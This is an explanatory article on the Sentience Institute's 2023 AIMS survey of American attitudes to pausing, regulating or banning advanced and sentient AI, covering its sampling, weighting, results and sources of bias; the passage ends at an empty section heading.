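# The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey on public support for pausing or banning advanced AI

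## What was the AIMS survey, and how was it carried out?

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a series of surveys in which the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit research organisation, asks American adults how they see artificial intelligence and how they think people should treat it. The institute first ran the survey in late 2021 and repeated it in spring 2023. Between May and July 2023, it also asked 1,099 adults a separate set of questions, called the AIMS supplement. These included questions about a six-month pause on some AI development, government regulation to slow it down, and a ban on AI smarter than humans. A majority favoured each of these measures, and campaigners for a pause used the figures.

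### The institute and the authors

Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis founded the Sentience Institute in June 2017. In *Introducing Sentience Institute*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) wrote that its purpose was to expand humanity's "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account. They said that race, sex, species and "substrate", the material a mind runs on, should not decide whether a being's interests count. Both founders came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to help others as much as possible, and their early work was about farmed animals. In late 2020 the institute added a second focus, artificial sentience, which is the possibility that some AI systems will have experiences of their own. The institute's *Expanding humanity's moral circle* page now lists "digital minds" as one of its two main subjects.

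AIMS began as a measure of moral concern for AI, and questions about slowing AI down came later. This matters for interpreting the results because a poll's sponsor may have a stake in the answers. The institute's stake is in moral concern for AI. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, the report on the supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) worried that public attention to the dangers of AI, though it might be useful, could make people less willing to give AI systems moral consideration.

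Janet Pauketat, a research fellow with a doctorate in psychological and brain sciences, is the first author of all the AIMS reports. Her co-authors on the main survey are Ali Ladak, who trained in economics and cognitive science, and Jacy Reese Anthis, whom the Sentience Institute describes as a writer and social scientist. Pauketat and Anthis collected the data for the supplement, and Justin Bullock joined them for the analysis and report.

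### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two main surveys. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. Kahn (2023) reported the letter on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

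On 3 April, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The Sentience Institute's researchers copied this question word for word into their supplement and added a second version, which replaced the signatories' warning with the critics' argument that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits.

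### Three surveys, two questionnaires

The main 2021 survey was meant as a baseline for tracking changes in opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) set out to measure how much moral consideration people gave to sentient AI and how this compared with their concern for animals and the environment. "Sentient AI" here means AI that can have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In spring 2023, the researchers gave the same questionnaire to a new sample to compare opinion before and after ChatGPT. They changed only how people entered two of their forecasts (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023, published under the same title).

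With the supplement, the institute hoped instead to learn what the public thought of the pace and growing capabilities of the most advanced models, according to an article in Humanist Perspectives. Pauketat and her co-authors described the supplement as a one-time addition to the series, with questions on safety, regulation and large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

| | Main survey 2021 | Main survey 2023 | Supplement 2023 |
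|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2021 | April–May 2023 | May–July 2023 |
| People | 1,232 | 1,169 | 1,099 |
| Questions | 86 | 86 | 111 |
| Six-month pause | no | no | yes |
| Campaigns and regulation to slow AI | no | no | yes |
| Bans on smarter-than-human AI and on very large data centers | no | no | yes |
| Bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids | yes | yes | yes |

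The question counts come from the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, a short summary that dates the 2023 fieldwork slightly later than the full reports do (April to June for the main survey, June to July for the supplement). AIMS has no earlier figures for the proposals closest to the open letter about GPT-4. Only the statements about banning sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids go back to 2021, before the letter, when they entered the survey as part of a study of attitudes to sentience.

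### Finding the respondents

All three surveys ran online. The researchers recruited participants from commercial panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. These panels included Dynata, Disqo and iSay, which belongs to the polling company Ipsos. In 2021, Ipsos filled quotas (set numbers of people) for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. The 2023 sample was meant to match the census on the same six characteristics.

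Quotas are seldom met exactly, so the researchers then weighted the answers using a procedure called raking. Raking adjusts how much each person's answers count until the age groups match the census, then does the same for gender, region and the other characteristics, repeating the cycle until all six match at once. The targets for the 2023 surveys came from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau.

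Weighting has a price, because a sample in which some people count for more than others carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. With a weight w for each of n people, the usual approximation is

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

and the effective sample size is n divided by this number. If everyone counts equally, the design effect is 1. For the supplement it was 1.02, which leaves an effective sample of 1,082 out of 1,099. The 2021 survey needed much heavier correction: its design effect was 1.308, and 1,232 people did the work of 942. The supplement, in other words, looked very much like the census on these six characteristics before any weighting.

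With an effective sample of 1,082, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,082)). The institute gives a margin of about 3 points for all its surveys. The margin is slightly wider for questions where the researchers exclude some respondents from the calculation.

### What "nationally representative" means here

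The researchers call their samples nationally representative. Strictly, the term applies to random samples, in which everyone in the country has a known chance of selection, and the formula for the margin of error assumes such a sample. The AIMS samples consist of panel volunteers and match the adult population on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. This method works to the extent that people who join panels think about AI as other people with the same characteristics do, which can't be checked with census data.

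The institute has since produced some evidence that the choice of panel can affect results. For the main survey of November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions to 1,099 adults from their usual panels (coincidentally the same number as in the supplement) and to 1,510 from Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, using its "Representative Sample" option. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* reports that the two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the items. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66 per cent in the usual panels and 57 per cent on Prolific.

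The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and far more used to AI: 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29 per cent in the usual panels. But demographics and experience with AI together accounted for less than 8 per cent of the gap between the samples on an index of support for bans on sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids. The researchers concluded that adjusting Prolific data to resemble their own would be hard. They regard their usual panels as the better guide, which is reasonable because those panels also match the census on education and income. Still, neither sample is a random draw from the population, and the samples differed by nine points on a ban question, much more than one would expect from a 3-point margin of error.

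### What respondents saw

Pauketat and her co-authors opened the supplement with definitions. They defined "robots/AIs" as any intelligent entity built by humans, with or without a body, including virtual copies of human brains. They also defined large language models and sentience. One of the ban statements used the term "artificial general intelligence", which refers to AI with broad, human-like abilities, but they did not define it.

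Questions on AI risk, safety and development came early in the survey, in random order. Most questions about the moral treatment of AI came later, partly to avoid influencing the answers on safety. The researchers put an instruction to choose "Agree" at the end of a statement about the history of robots to catch people who were clicking without reading. They also added three fake names, such as "Talos Systems", to a list of AI companies and products to catch people who claim to have heard of everything.

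The researchers preregistered each survey by lodging their plans with a public registry, the Open Science Framework, before the analysis. This makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The plans did not include the supplement's analysis of how age, politics and other traits predicted people's attitudes. Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have put the data online for anyone to use in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, and the analysis code is also public.

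### How the survey counts agreement

The slowdown and ban statements are written in the first person, for example "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." The supplement also contained reversed versions beginning "I oppose". The response options were three levels of disagreement and three of agreement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", plus "no opinion". The published percentage is the share of respondents with an opinion who somewhat agreed, agreed or strongly agreed.

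For the pause question, by contrast, the percentage is the share of all respondents who somewhat or strongly supported a pause. Respondents who were unsure stay in the total, which lowers the figure. The percentage for the question on the pace of AI development is likewise the share of all respondents who answered that it is too fast.

If 50 out of 100 people are in favour of something, 30 are against and 20 do not know, support is 50 per cent by the method used for the pause question. It is 62.5 per cent by the method used for the ban statements, which leaves out the 20 who do not know. The size of the difference depends on how many people have no opinion. In the 2021 survey, an average of 15 per cent chose that answer on the bans on sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids.

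The researchers left people with no opinion out of the percentages, but kept them when combining several statements into an index, placing them at the midpoint of the scale. They did this partly because, as they wrote in the 2021 report, excluding these people could bias the estimates if they differed systematically from everyone else. That concern also applies to the percentages.

### Publication and later surveys

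The institute posted its reports on the 2023 main survey and the supplement as preprints, then published them on its website a few days later, on 10 September 2023. A 2024 preprint, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, used both main surveys and the supplement, with 3,500 respondents across the three. In April 2025, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2025) announced the preprint's publication as a peer-reviewed paper at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) used only the main surveys.

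The paper most closely related to the slowdown and ban statements is one Bullock led in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the paper found that trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems, together with perceptions of risk, predicts support for both mild measures, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning data centers.

The Sentience Institute's researchers say on their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* page that they intend to repeat the survey periodically. The 2024 survey used the main questionnaire, so it asked again about banning sentient AI but left out the pause question, the slowdown statements, and the questions about banning smarter-than-human AI and large data centers. In 2025 the institute ran the main survey again with a new supplement. Pauketat's summary does not list the supplement's questions,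 and as of early 2026 the institute's only published answers on a pause were from the summer of 2023.

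## What did people say about pausing, slowing and banning AI?

All eight proposals in the supplement for pausing, slowing or banning some form of AI won majority support. The least popular was a ban on AI smarter than humans, at 62.9 per cent, and the most popular was a ban on robot-human hybrids, at 72.3 per cent. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) give the full set of figures in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*:

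| Proposal | Support | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69.1% | all respondents |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | 71.3% | people with an opinion |
| Government regulation that slows AI development | 71.0% | people with an opinion |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | 62.9% | people with an opinion |
| Global ban on data centers large enough to train it | 64.4% | people with an opinion |
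| Global ban on sentient AI | 69.5% | people with an opinion |
| Global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71.1% | people with an opinion |
| Global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72.3% | people with an opinion |

The pause appears slightly less popular than campaigns or regulation only because its percentage counts people who were unsure in the total. *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (Humanist Perspectives, 2023) gives lower figures from the same survey, such as 64 per cent for regulation and 57 per cent for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, but the same 69 per cent for the pause. These appear to be shares of all respondents, and on that basis the pause has more support than regulation or the ban.

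Respondents made almost no distinction between campaigns and regulation, although only regulation can force companies to slow down. They also answered the two statements about smarter-than-human AI in nearly the same way. The one about data centers is more drastic because it calls for a worldwide limit on physical infrastructure. It resembles a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in Time magazine, days after the open letter, that a pause was not enough. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system. His article inspired some of Pauketat and colleagues' statements on risk and safety.

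The bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids had the most support, although they have little to do with the systems the open letter was about. The researchers did not define either term. The Sentience Institute presumed that people were thinking of futuristic cases, not hearing aids or prosthetic limbs. It suggested that the answers might reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky, or a prejudice against minds and bodies made of unfamiliar material, and it wanted more research before anyone based policy on them. If general unease explains the support for these two bans, it probably explains part of the support for the others too.

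The percentages also don't show how strongly people agreed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives average answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 means no opinion and 5 means "somewhat agree". The averages were all slightly below "somewhat agree": 4.90 for regulation, 4.88 for campaigns, 4.82 for the ban on sentient AI, 4.66 for the ban on smarter-than-human AI and 4.64 for the ban on data centers. Opinions varied a great deal. The standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average, were between 1.8 and 2.0, close to the 2.0 that would result if answers were spread evenly over all seven points.

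### The pace of AI development

When asked about the pace of AI development, 48.9 per cent of respondents said it was too fast, 30.0 per cent said it was fine, 2.5 per cent said it was too slow and 18.6 per cent were not sure.

Of all respondents, 69.1% supported the pause and 48.9% said AI was moving too fast, so at least a fifth of the sample supported a pause without saying that AI was moving too fast. Some of them may have seen a six-month pause as a precaution with little downside. They had also read in the pause question that more than 1,000 technology leaders were worried, whereas the question on pace included no argument for either side.

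### Beliefs about danger and control

Among people with an opinion, 47.9 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 72.4 per cent agreed that its safety is one of the most important issues in the world today. Yet 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems.

The researchers also repeated a YouGov question on how concerned people were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 52 per cent of all respondents were at least somewhat concerned. This is oddly close to the share who agreed with the extinction statement, because thinking that something is likely is a much stronger position than being concerned that it is possible. Some people may have agreed with the extinction statement to express worry about AI in general.

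Respondents found extinction the least convincing danger. On the same seven-point scale, the average answer was 3.86 for the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 4.39 for the statement that AI may harm the respondent personally, 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 5.07 for harm to future generations. The last three statements are based on a survey on climate change. Many people who wanted AI slowed down must have had less extreme harms in mind, since 71 per cent supported regulation and fewer than half expected extinction.

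Respondents also thought that very advanced AI was close. The median forecast was two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 34 per cent thought artificial general intelligence already existed and 24 per cent thought superintelligence did. The researchers had not defined these terms, so it is hard to know what people had in mind when they supported a ban on artificial general intelligence "smarter than humans", and some may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

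### Trust in companies and governments

According to Pauketat and colleagues, 23 per cent of respondents trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, 49 per cent did not and 29 per cent were not sure. Twenty-seven per cent trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions, less than half the share who agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These last two questions differ in how unsure respondents were counted, but they are also about different things. Someone may think that humanity will keep control of AI because others will step in where its makers fail.

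Respondents rated their trust in six "parts" of AI systems (training data, algorithms, output, engineers, companies and governments) on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Governments had the lowest average, 3.09, compared with 3.42 for companies. The Sentience Institute found this striking, given that most people wanted governments to regulate AI.

Part of the explanation may be that people thought governments could regulate AI, whether or not they trusted them. More people said yes than no when asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI development, by a gap of about 28 percentage points, based on the average that Bullock and colleagues report. When asked whether governments can enforce such regulation effectively, people also leaned toward agreement, with an average answer of 4.79 out of 7. A person who trusts neither companies nor governments could still prefer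 that someone with legal authority restrain the companies.

### What predicted support

The Sentience Institute wrote in its announcement of the results, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, that low trust in AI companies "translates to widespread support for slowdowns and regulation". The percentages alone can't establish this, because they don't show whether the people who distrusted companies were the same people who wanted regulation. Bullock and colleagues examined such links with a regression, a statistical method for predicting one answer from several others.

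Each person received two scores. The slowdown score averages three answers: support for public campaigns, support for regulation that slows AI, and opposition to such regulation. The last is reversed so that a high number always means support for slowing down. The ban score averages the answers on smarter-than-human AI, large data centers and sentient AI, but leaves out those on enhanced humans and hybrids. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, so people who wanted AI slowed down also tended to favour bans.

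The regression then predicts each score with an equation of this form:

score = constant + b₁ × perceived risk + b₂ × trust in government + b₃ × trust in companies + b₄ × trust in AI + personal characteristics + error

Perceived risk is the average of the four answers on extinction and harm. The personal characteristics are age, gender, ethnicity, income, education, political orientation and how often the person comes across AI. Each b is the expected change in the score when its factor rises and the others stay the same. Bullock and colleagues measured these changes in standard deviations so that factors on different scales can be compared.

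They built the model in three steps. Personal characteristics alone explained 8 per cent of the variation in slowdown scores and 6 per cent in ban scores. In other words, predictions that used them had squared errors only 6 to 8 per cent smaller than guessing the average for everyone. Older people and women were somewhat more supportive of both kinds of measure. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans, but political orientation made no difference to support for slowing AI down, and education made no difference to either. The second step added trust and the third added perceived risk:

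| | Slowing, with trust | Slowing, with trust and risk | Bans, with trust | Bans, with trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. If two people were otherwise alike but differed by one standard deviation in perceived risk (1.62 points on the seven-point scale), the model predicts that the more worried one would score about 0.8 points higher on slowing AI and almost a full point higher on bans.

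People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI down, which fits the institute's announcement. But the announcement's example was the 63 per cent who supported banning smarter-than-human AI, and trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans once the model included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust may matter mainly because it affects how dangerous people think AI is.

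The researchers conclude that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but in the simple correlation, people who trusted governments more were *less* likely to want AI slowed down (−0.28). This is because people who trusted governments also tended to trust companies (0.68) and AI (0.62), and those people saw less need to slow down. Trust in government goes with more support only when the model compares people with equal trust in companies and AI.

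The trust measure also covers more than trust, since two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust rating, the coefficients for the two scores in the model without perceived risk fell from 0.23 and 0.20 to 0.09 for both. Believing that governments are able to regulate AI therefore seems to account for much of the link.

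None of these numbers establishes what causes people to support a ban. Fear of AI may lead people to want it restricted, but people who already want it stopped, perhaps because they dislike technology companies or worry about their jobs, may rate its dangers higher for that reason. A general distrust of new technology could also produce both attitudes. Bullock and colleagues took the predictors and the scores from the same questionnaire, so a habit of answering in a certain way could make two attitudes look more closely related than they are. They tested for this and found that a single common factor accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the answers, below the usual warning level of 50 per cent, but they do not regard the test as conclusive. They also did not preregister their hypotheses. Finding out whether perceived risk increases support for bans would require an experiment, such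 as giving a random half of the participants an article about the dangers of AI and then asking everyone the same questions.

### Caution about AI and moral concern for it

Support for bans could in principle come from sympathy for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger partly inspired the statement on sentient AI. In 2021 he called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could give machines conscious experience, because he thought it might create new forms of suffering. If most supporters of bans thought like Metzinger, they would also be the people most concerned about how humans treat AI.

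Pauketat and colleagues found the opposite. They combined the three statements on banning sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids into an index of caution. People who scored high on it tended to see AI as a threat and as a risk to human existence. They also tended to trust AI less, feel less positive about it, see less of a mind in large language models and care less about how people treat AI. People who supported a bill of rights for sentient AI tended to score lower on the index. The researchers had found a similar trade-off in both main surveys.

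According to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 68 per cent of respondents agreed that people must not cause large language models unnecessary suffering if the models develop the capacity to suffer, and 53 per cent supported campaigns against the exploitation of AI. Since about 70 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, many respondents must have wanted both to prevent such systems and to treat them decently if they came to exist.

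The pattern is still awkward for an organisation that wants to widen the moral circle, which is why Pauketat and colleagues worried about media attention to the dangers of AI. They also feared that casting AI as a villain, or refusing moral standing to systems that deserve it, could contribute to suffering and to conflict between humans and AI. Their data can't show whether warnings about AI reduce moral concern for it. Feeling threatened by AI might make people less willing to see a mind in it, but seeing a mind in it might also make them feel less threatened. The researchers called for experiments to find out.

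## How far can the percentages be trusted?

More people favoured slowing AI down than opposed it in 2023, however pollsters asked the question. The size of that lead is much less certain. The least popular of the eight proposals to pause, slow or ban AI was the ban on smarter-than-human AI, which may not have had majority support among all adults.

### People with no opinion

The percentages for the slowdown and ban statements leave out everyone who chose "no opinion". If a share d of respondents made that choice, then

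support among all respondents = published percentage × (1 − d)

Published support for the ban on smarter-than-human AI is 62.9 per cent. It falls to half of all respondents when d is 20.5 per cent (1 − 50/62.9). The corresponding value of d is 22.4 per cent for the ban on large data centers, 28.1 per cent for the ban on sentient AI and 29.6 per cent for regulation.

The lower figures in the Humanist Perspectives article can be used to estimate d, the share of respondents with no opinion. If 57 per cent of all respondents supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI, about 9 per cent had no opinion on it (1 − 57/62.9). The same calculation for regulation, with 64 per cent, gives about 10 per cent. Even if 15 per cent had no opinion, as on the bans in the 2021 survey, 53.5 per cent of all respondents would have supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI. Leaving these people out therefore adds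 six or seven points to the published figures, but there would still be majorities if they were included.

### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which is called acquiescence bias. It can inflate support for all the slowdown and ban statements, because agreeing with any of them counts as support. To measure this bias, the researchers included the reversed statement about regulation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the 2024 preprint, reports that 71.0 per cent agreed that they supported regulation that slows AI down, and 36.7 per cent agreed that they opposed it.

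A consistent person with an opinion agrees with exactly one of these statements, so the two percentages should add up to about 100. They add up to 107.7. If s is the true level of support and the habit of agreeing adds b points to both statements, then

s + b = 71.0

(100 − s) + b = 36.7

Adding the two equations gives b = 3.85, so s = 67.15. Averaging the two wordings also gives about 67 per cent, since 71.0 per cent agreed that they supported regulation and 63.3 per cent disagreed that they opposed it.

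Anthis and colleagues write that substantial majorities supported campaigns and regulation "even when accounting for acquiescence bias". This is right for regulation, which 63 per cent supported even with the less favourable wording. But they had no reversed statement about campaigns or any of the bans. The correction for regulation may also be too small, because Pauketat and colleagues put both statements in the same questionnaire, and some people probably noticed the reversal and made their answers match.

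If the habit of agreeing also added 3.85 points to support for the ban on smarter-than-human AI, true support was 59 per cent of people with an opinion, or about 54 per cent of everyone. That is only just outside the margin of error. The effect could well be larger for this ban, because people who have never thought about a subject have less to base an answer on than people who already have views about government regulation.

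### The wording of the pause question

Acquiescence is less of a problem for the pause question, which asked people to choose between supporting and opposing a pause. But respondents also read in the question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and why. The version with the critics' argument about the benefits of AI drew 65.9 per cent support, only 3.2 points less than the original.

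This is a weak test of the wording. Pauketat and colleagues list both versions in one questionnaire and describe no random split, so the same people apparently answered both. Someone who has just supported a pause is likely to support it again, and anyone who saw the original version first had already read the leaders' warning. A better test would have shown each version to a random half of the sample. Anthis and colleagues say they did not vary the wording systematically because the survey was already long.

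Other polls from April 2023 are more informative. When YouGov (2023) first asked the question, 41 per cent strongly supported a pause and 28 per cent somewhat supported it, a total of 69 per cent. The supplement's figure of 69.1 per cent is almost identical, which is good evidence that the same wording produces the same result in a different sample a few weeks later, though it is not evidence that the wording is neutral.

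YouGov also ran a poll with three different wordings, and support ranged from 58 to 61 per cent. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organisation, then tried to write a more neutral question. It mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, added the opposing view of other technology leaders, and let people answer that they were neutral. Fifty-one per cent supported a pause.

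| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, version with an opposing argument | 60% | 21% | 19% | 74% |
| Rethink Priorities | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

The neutral option cannot be the only reason for the lower support, because support also falls in the last column, which leaves out everyone who did not take a side. Rethink Priorities suggested that its wording might be the reason, and its sample may have mattered too. The 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, where Pauketat and colleagues later found nine points less support for banning sentient AI than in their usual panels. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results for age, education, income, party and other characteristics, but in the Sentience Institute's comparison these characteristics explained little of the gap.

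It is also unclear why YouGov's first poll found so much more support than its second. Different wordings within the second poll changed support by only three points, and one of them also cited the 1,000 leaders. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all the polls, but estimates of their share of the population ranged from half to more than two thirds.

Beliefs about extinction varied even more between polls. In the supplement, 47.9 per cent of people with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. When YouGov asked how likely this was, 44 per cent said at least somewhat likely, so agreeing out of habit is probably not the main reason for the high figure. Neither question had a time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely, and only 9 per cent did for the next 10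 years. The higher figures probably include many people thinking of a distant future.

### The effect of the other questions

The researchers put three of the ban statements in both of their 2023 surveys, and all three had more support in the supplement:

| Proposed global ban | Main survey, April–May | Supplement, May–July | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 61.5% | 69.5% | 8.0 points |
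| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% | 5.3 points |
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% | 4.5 points |

Anthis and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the supplement took place later, its other questions focused more on risks to humans, and random samples vary. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for sentient AI. With effective samples of 1,109 and 1,082, the margin of error for the difference between the two surveys is about 4 points, half the observed gap.

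Timing is a possible explanation, but it does not fit well with later results. When the researchers used the main questionnaire again in late 2024, 66 per cent of respondents from their usual panels supported a ban on sentient AI, still less than in the supplement. If the supplement measured a real jump in public opinion, support must have fallen afterwards. The simpler explanation is that answering questions about extinction and losing control of AI makes people more willing to ban it.

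The main survey's lower figures may be skewed too, because its questions were largely about the suffering and rights of sentient AI, which may have made people more reluctant to ban it. Even a neutral questionnaire might not reveal a true level of support, since public opinion on such an unfamiliar subject may not be fixed.

The pause question, the slowdown statements and the other two bans were only in the supplement, so there is no similar comparison for them. As a rough test, one can assume that the supplement's other questions added between 4.5 and 8 points to these as well, and combine this with the earlier corrections:

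| | Regulation that slows AI | Ban on smarter-than-human AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 71% | 63% |
| Corrected for acquiescence | 67% | 59% |
| Also counting people with no opinion | 61% | 54% |
| Also corrected for the other questions | 53–56% | 46–49% |

These corrections are partly guesswork, because the ban's corrections for acquiescence and for the influence of the other questions come from different statements. They may also overlap, since a questionnaire about danger could have the most effect on people who agree easily. Even with every correction at its largest, a majority would still support regulation. The ban on smarter-than-human AI would lose its majority, but supporters would still outnumber opponents.

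### What people thought they were banning

Pauketat and colleagues left "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" undefined because they wanted to know how people responded to the terms without a researcher's definition. This is reasonable for a study of how the public understands AI, but it makes the answers harder to use as evidence for a particular policy.

For the 34 per cent of respondents who thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, a ban could have meant stopping work on products they had heard of or used. For others, it meant preventing something that no one had built. Some may have been thinking of a robot from a film. The percentage combines support for all of these very different policies.

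The technical term probably did not produce the majority, however, since 64.4 per cent also supported the ban on data centers, and that statement referred simply to "AI systems that are smarter than humans". Most supporters also seem unlikely to have wanted to get rid of AI altogether. AI Impacts, a research group that had collected some 28 polls from that year, concluded in its review *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Pauketat and colleagues similarly interpreted their own results as support for slower development "without stopping development altogether". Their summary is cautious, given that more than 60 per cent of people with an opinion favoured each of five bans.

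Rethink Priorities raised a more basic doubt, warning that questions on such a new and complicated topic might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. It had begun qualitative research to find out how people think about AI. A definition would not solve this problem, because someone who first hears of artificial general intelligence in a questionnaire can read a definition, agree that the technology sounds dangerous and have no view about it a week later.

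### Did support for bans rise after ChatGPT?

In the main survey, support for banning sentient AI rose from 57.7 per cent in 2021 to 61.5 per cent in 2023. If opinion had stayed the same, the probability of seeing a change at least this large (the p-value) would be 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

But Anthis and colleagues compared 93 items and indices between the two years. With a threshold of 0.05, four or five would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed. They therefore adjusted the p-values so that, on average, no more than 10 per cent of the changes they called significant would be false alarms. The change in support for a ban on sentient AI narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.1005 against a cutoff of 0.1.

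Missing a threshold so narrowly is weak evidence about whether the rise was real, but the institute's publications described the rise differently. In the full report on the 2023 main survey, Pauketat and colleagues listed nine significant changes and described the increased support for bans as a raw change that would need future data to confirm. In its public summary, posted alongside the reports, the Sentience Institute described "significant increases" in support for banning sentience-related AI technologies. The abstract of the peer-reviewed paper also states without qualification that people became more opposed to building digital minds.

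The 2024 survey suggests that the institute was premature rather than wrong. Support for the ban was 66 per cent, about 8 points higher than in 2021. That increase is roughly twice the margin of error for comparing the two surveys. It is harder to attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because much else happened in AI between 2021 and 2024.

The level of support in the first survey was more surprising than the later increase. Before that survey, forecasters' median prediction was that 24.4 per cent would support a ban on sentient AI, and the result was 33 points higher. None of the weaknesses described here is large enough to explain that gap.

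### Costs, other countries and votes

The researchers never asked people whether they would accept slower medical research or lower economic growth in return for more safety. The critics' version of the pause question mentioned "enormous social and economic benefits" but did not include this trade-off. For mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, the researchers did include a balanced question, giving arguments on both sides and asking people to answer on a scale from opposition to support. Support was 39.3 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for a plain statement with no arguments, so balancing a question does not always change answers much.

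Anthis and colleagues point to a later poll that did set benefits against risks. YouGov conducted it for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Respondents read that faster development could make people "healthier and happier", but also that it "poses safety risks and could upend the economy". Eighty-two per cent chose to go slowly and deliberately, and 8 per cent chose to speed up. This is strong evidence that people prefer caution even when they hear about benefits, though going "slowly and deliberately" is easy to favour and does not commit anyone to a particular law.

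The questions also leave out competition with other countries. Four of the five ban statements specified a global ban, which assumes that every country takes part. The statement on regulation did not specify which government would regulate or whether others would too. Someone counted as a supporter of limits on data centers could favor a worldwide limit but oppose an American one that left Chinese companies free to continue.

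The researchers also didn't ask whether a candidate's position on AI would affect anyone's vote. The closest they came was asking whether people would consider donating to an organisation that works to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and people can say yes to that without ever donating. Anthis and colleagues accept that attitudes often differ from behaviour, but argue that attitudes can matter more for policy. Many people vote for compulsory recycling, for example, although few recycled before it was compulsory. The argument applies quite well to a pause on AI, because no individual can pause it alone. But it depends on voters caring enough about AI for politicians to notice, and AI Impacts found that hardly anyone in 2023 considered AI the most important political issue.

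## How did pause advocates use the results, and what happened next?

When the Sentience Institute announced its results in September 2023, its press release opened with distrust of AI companies and the 63 per cent who supported banning AI smarter than humans. It did not mention that 69 per cent supported a six-month pause, and neither did the longer list of results that Pauketat and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Pause campaigners cited the figure as one poll among many, but there is no sign that it changed a law or a company's plans.

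### The institute's own messages

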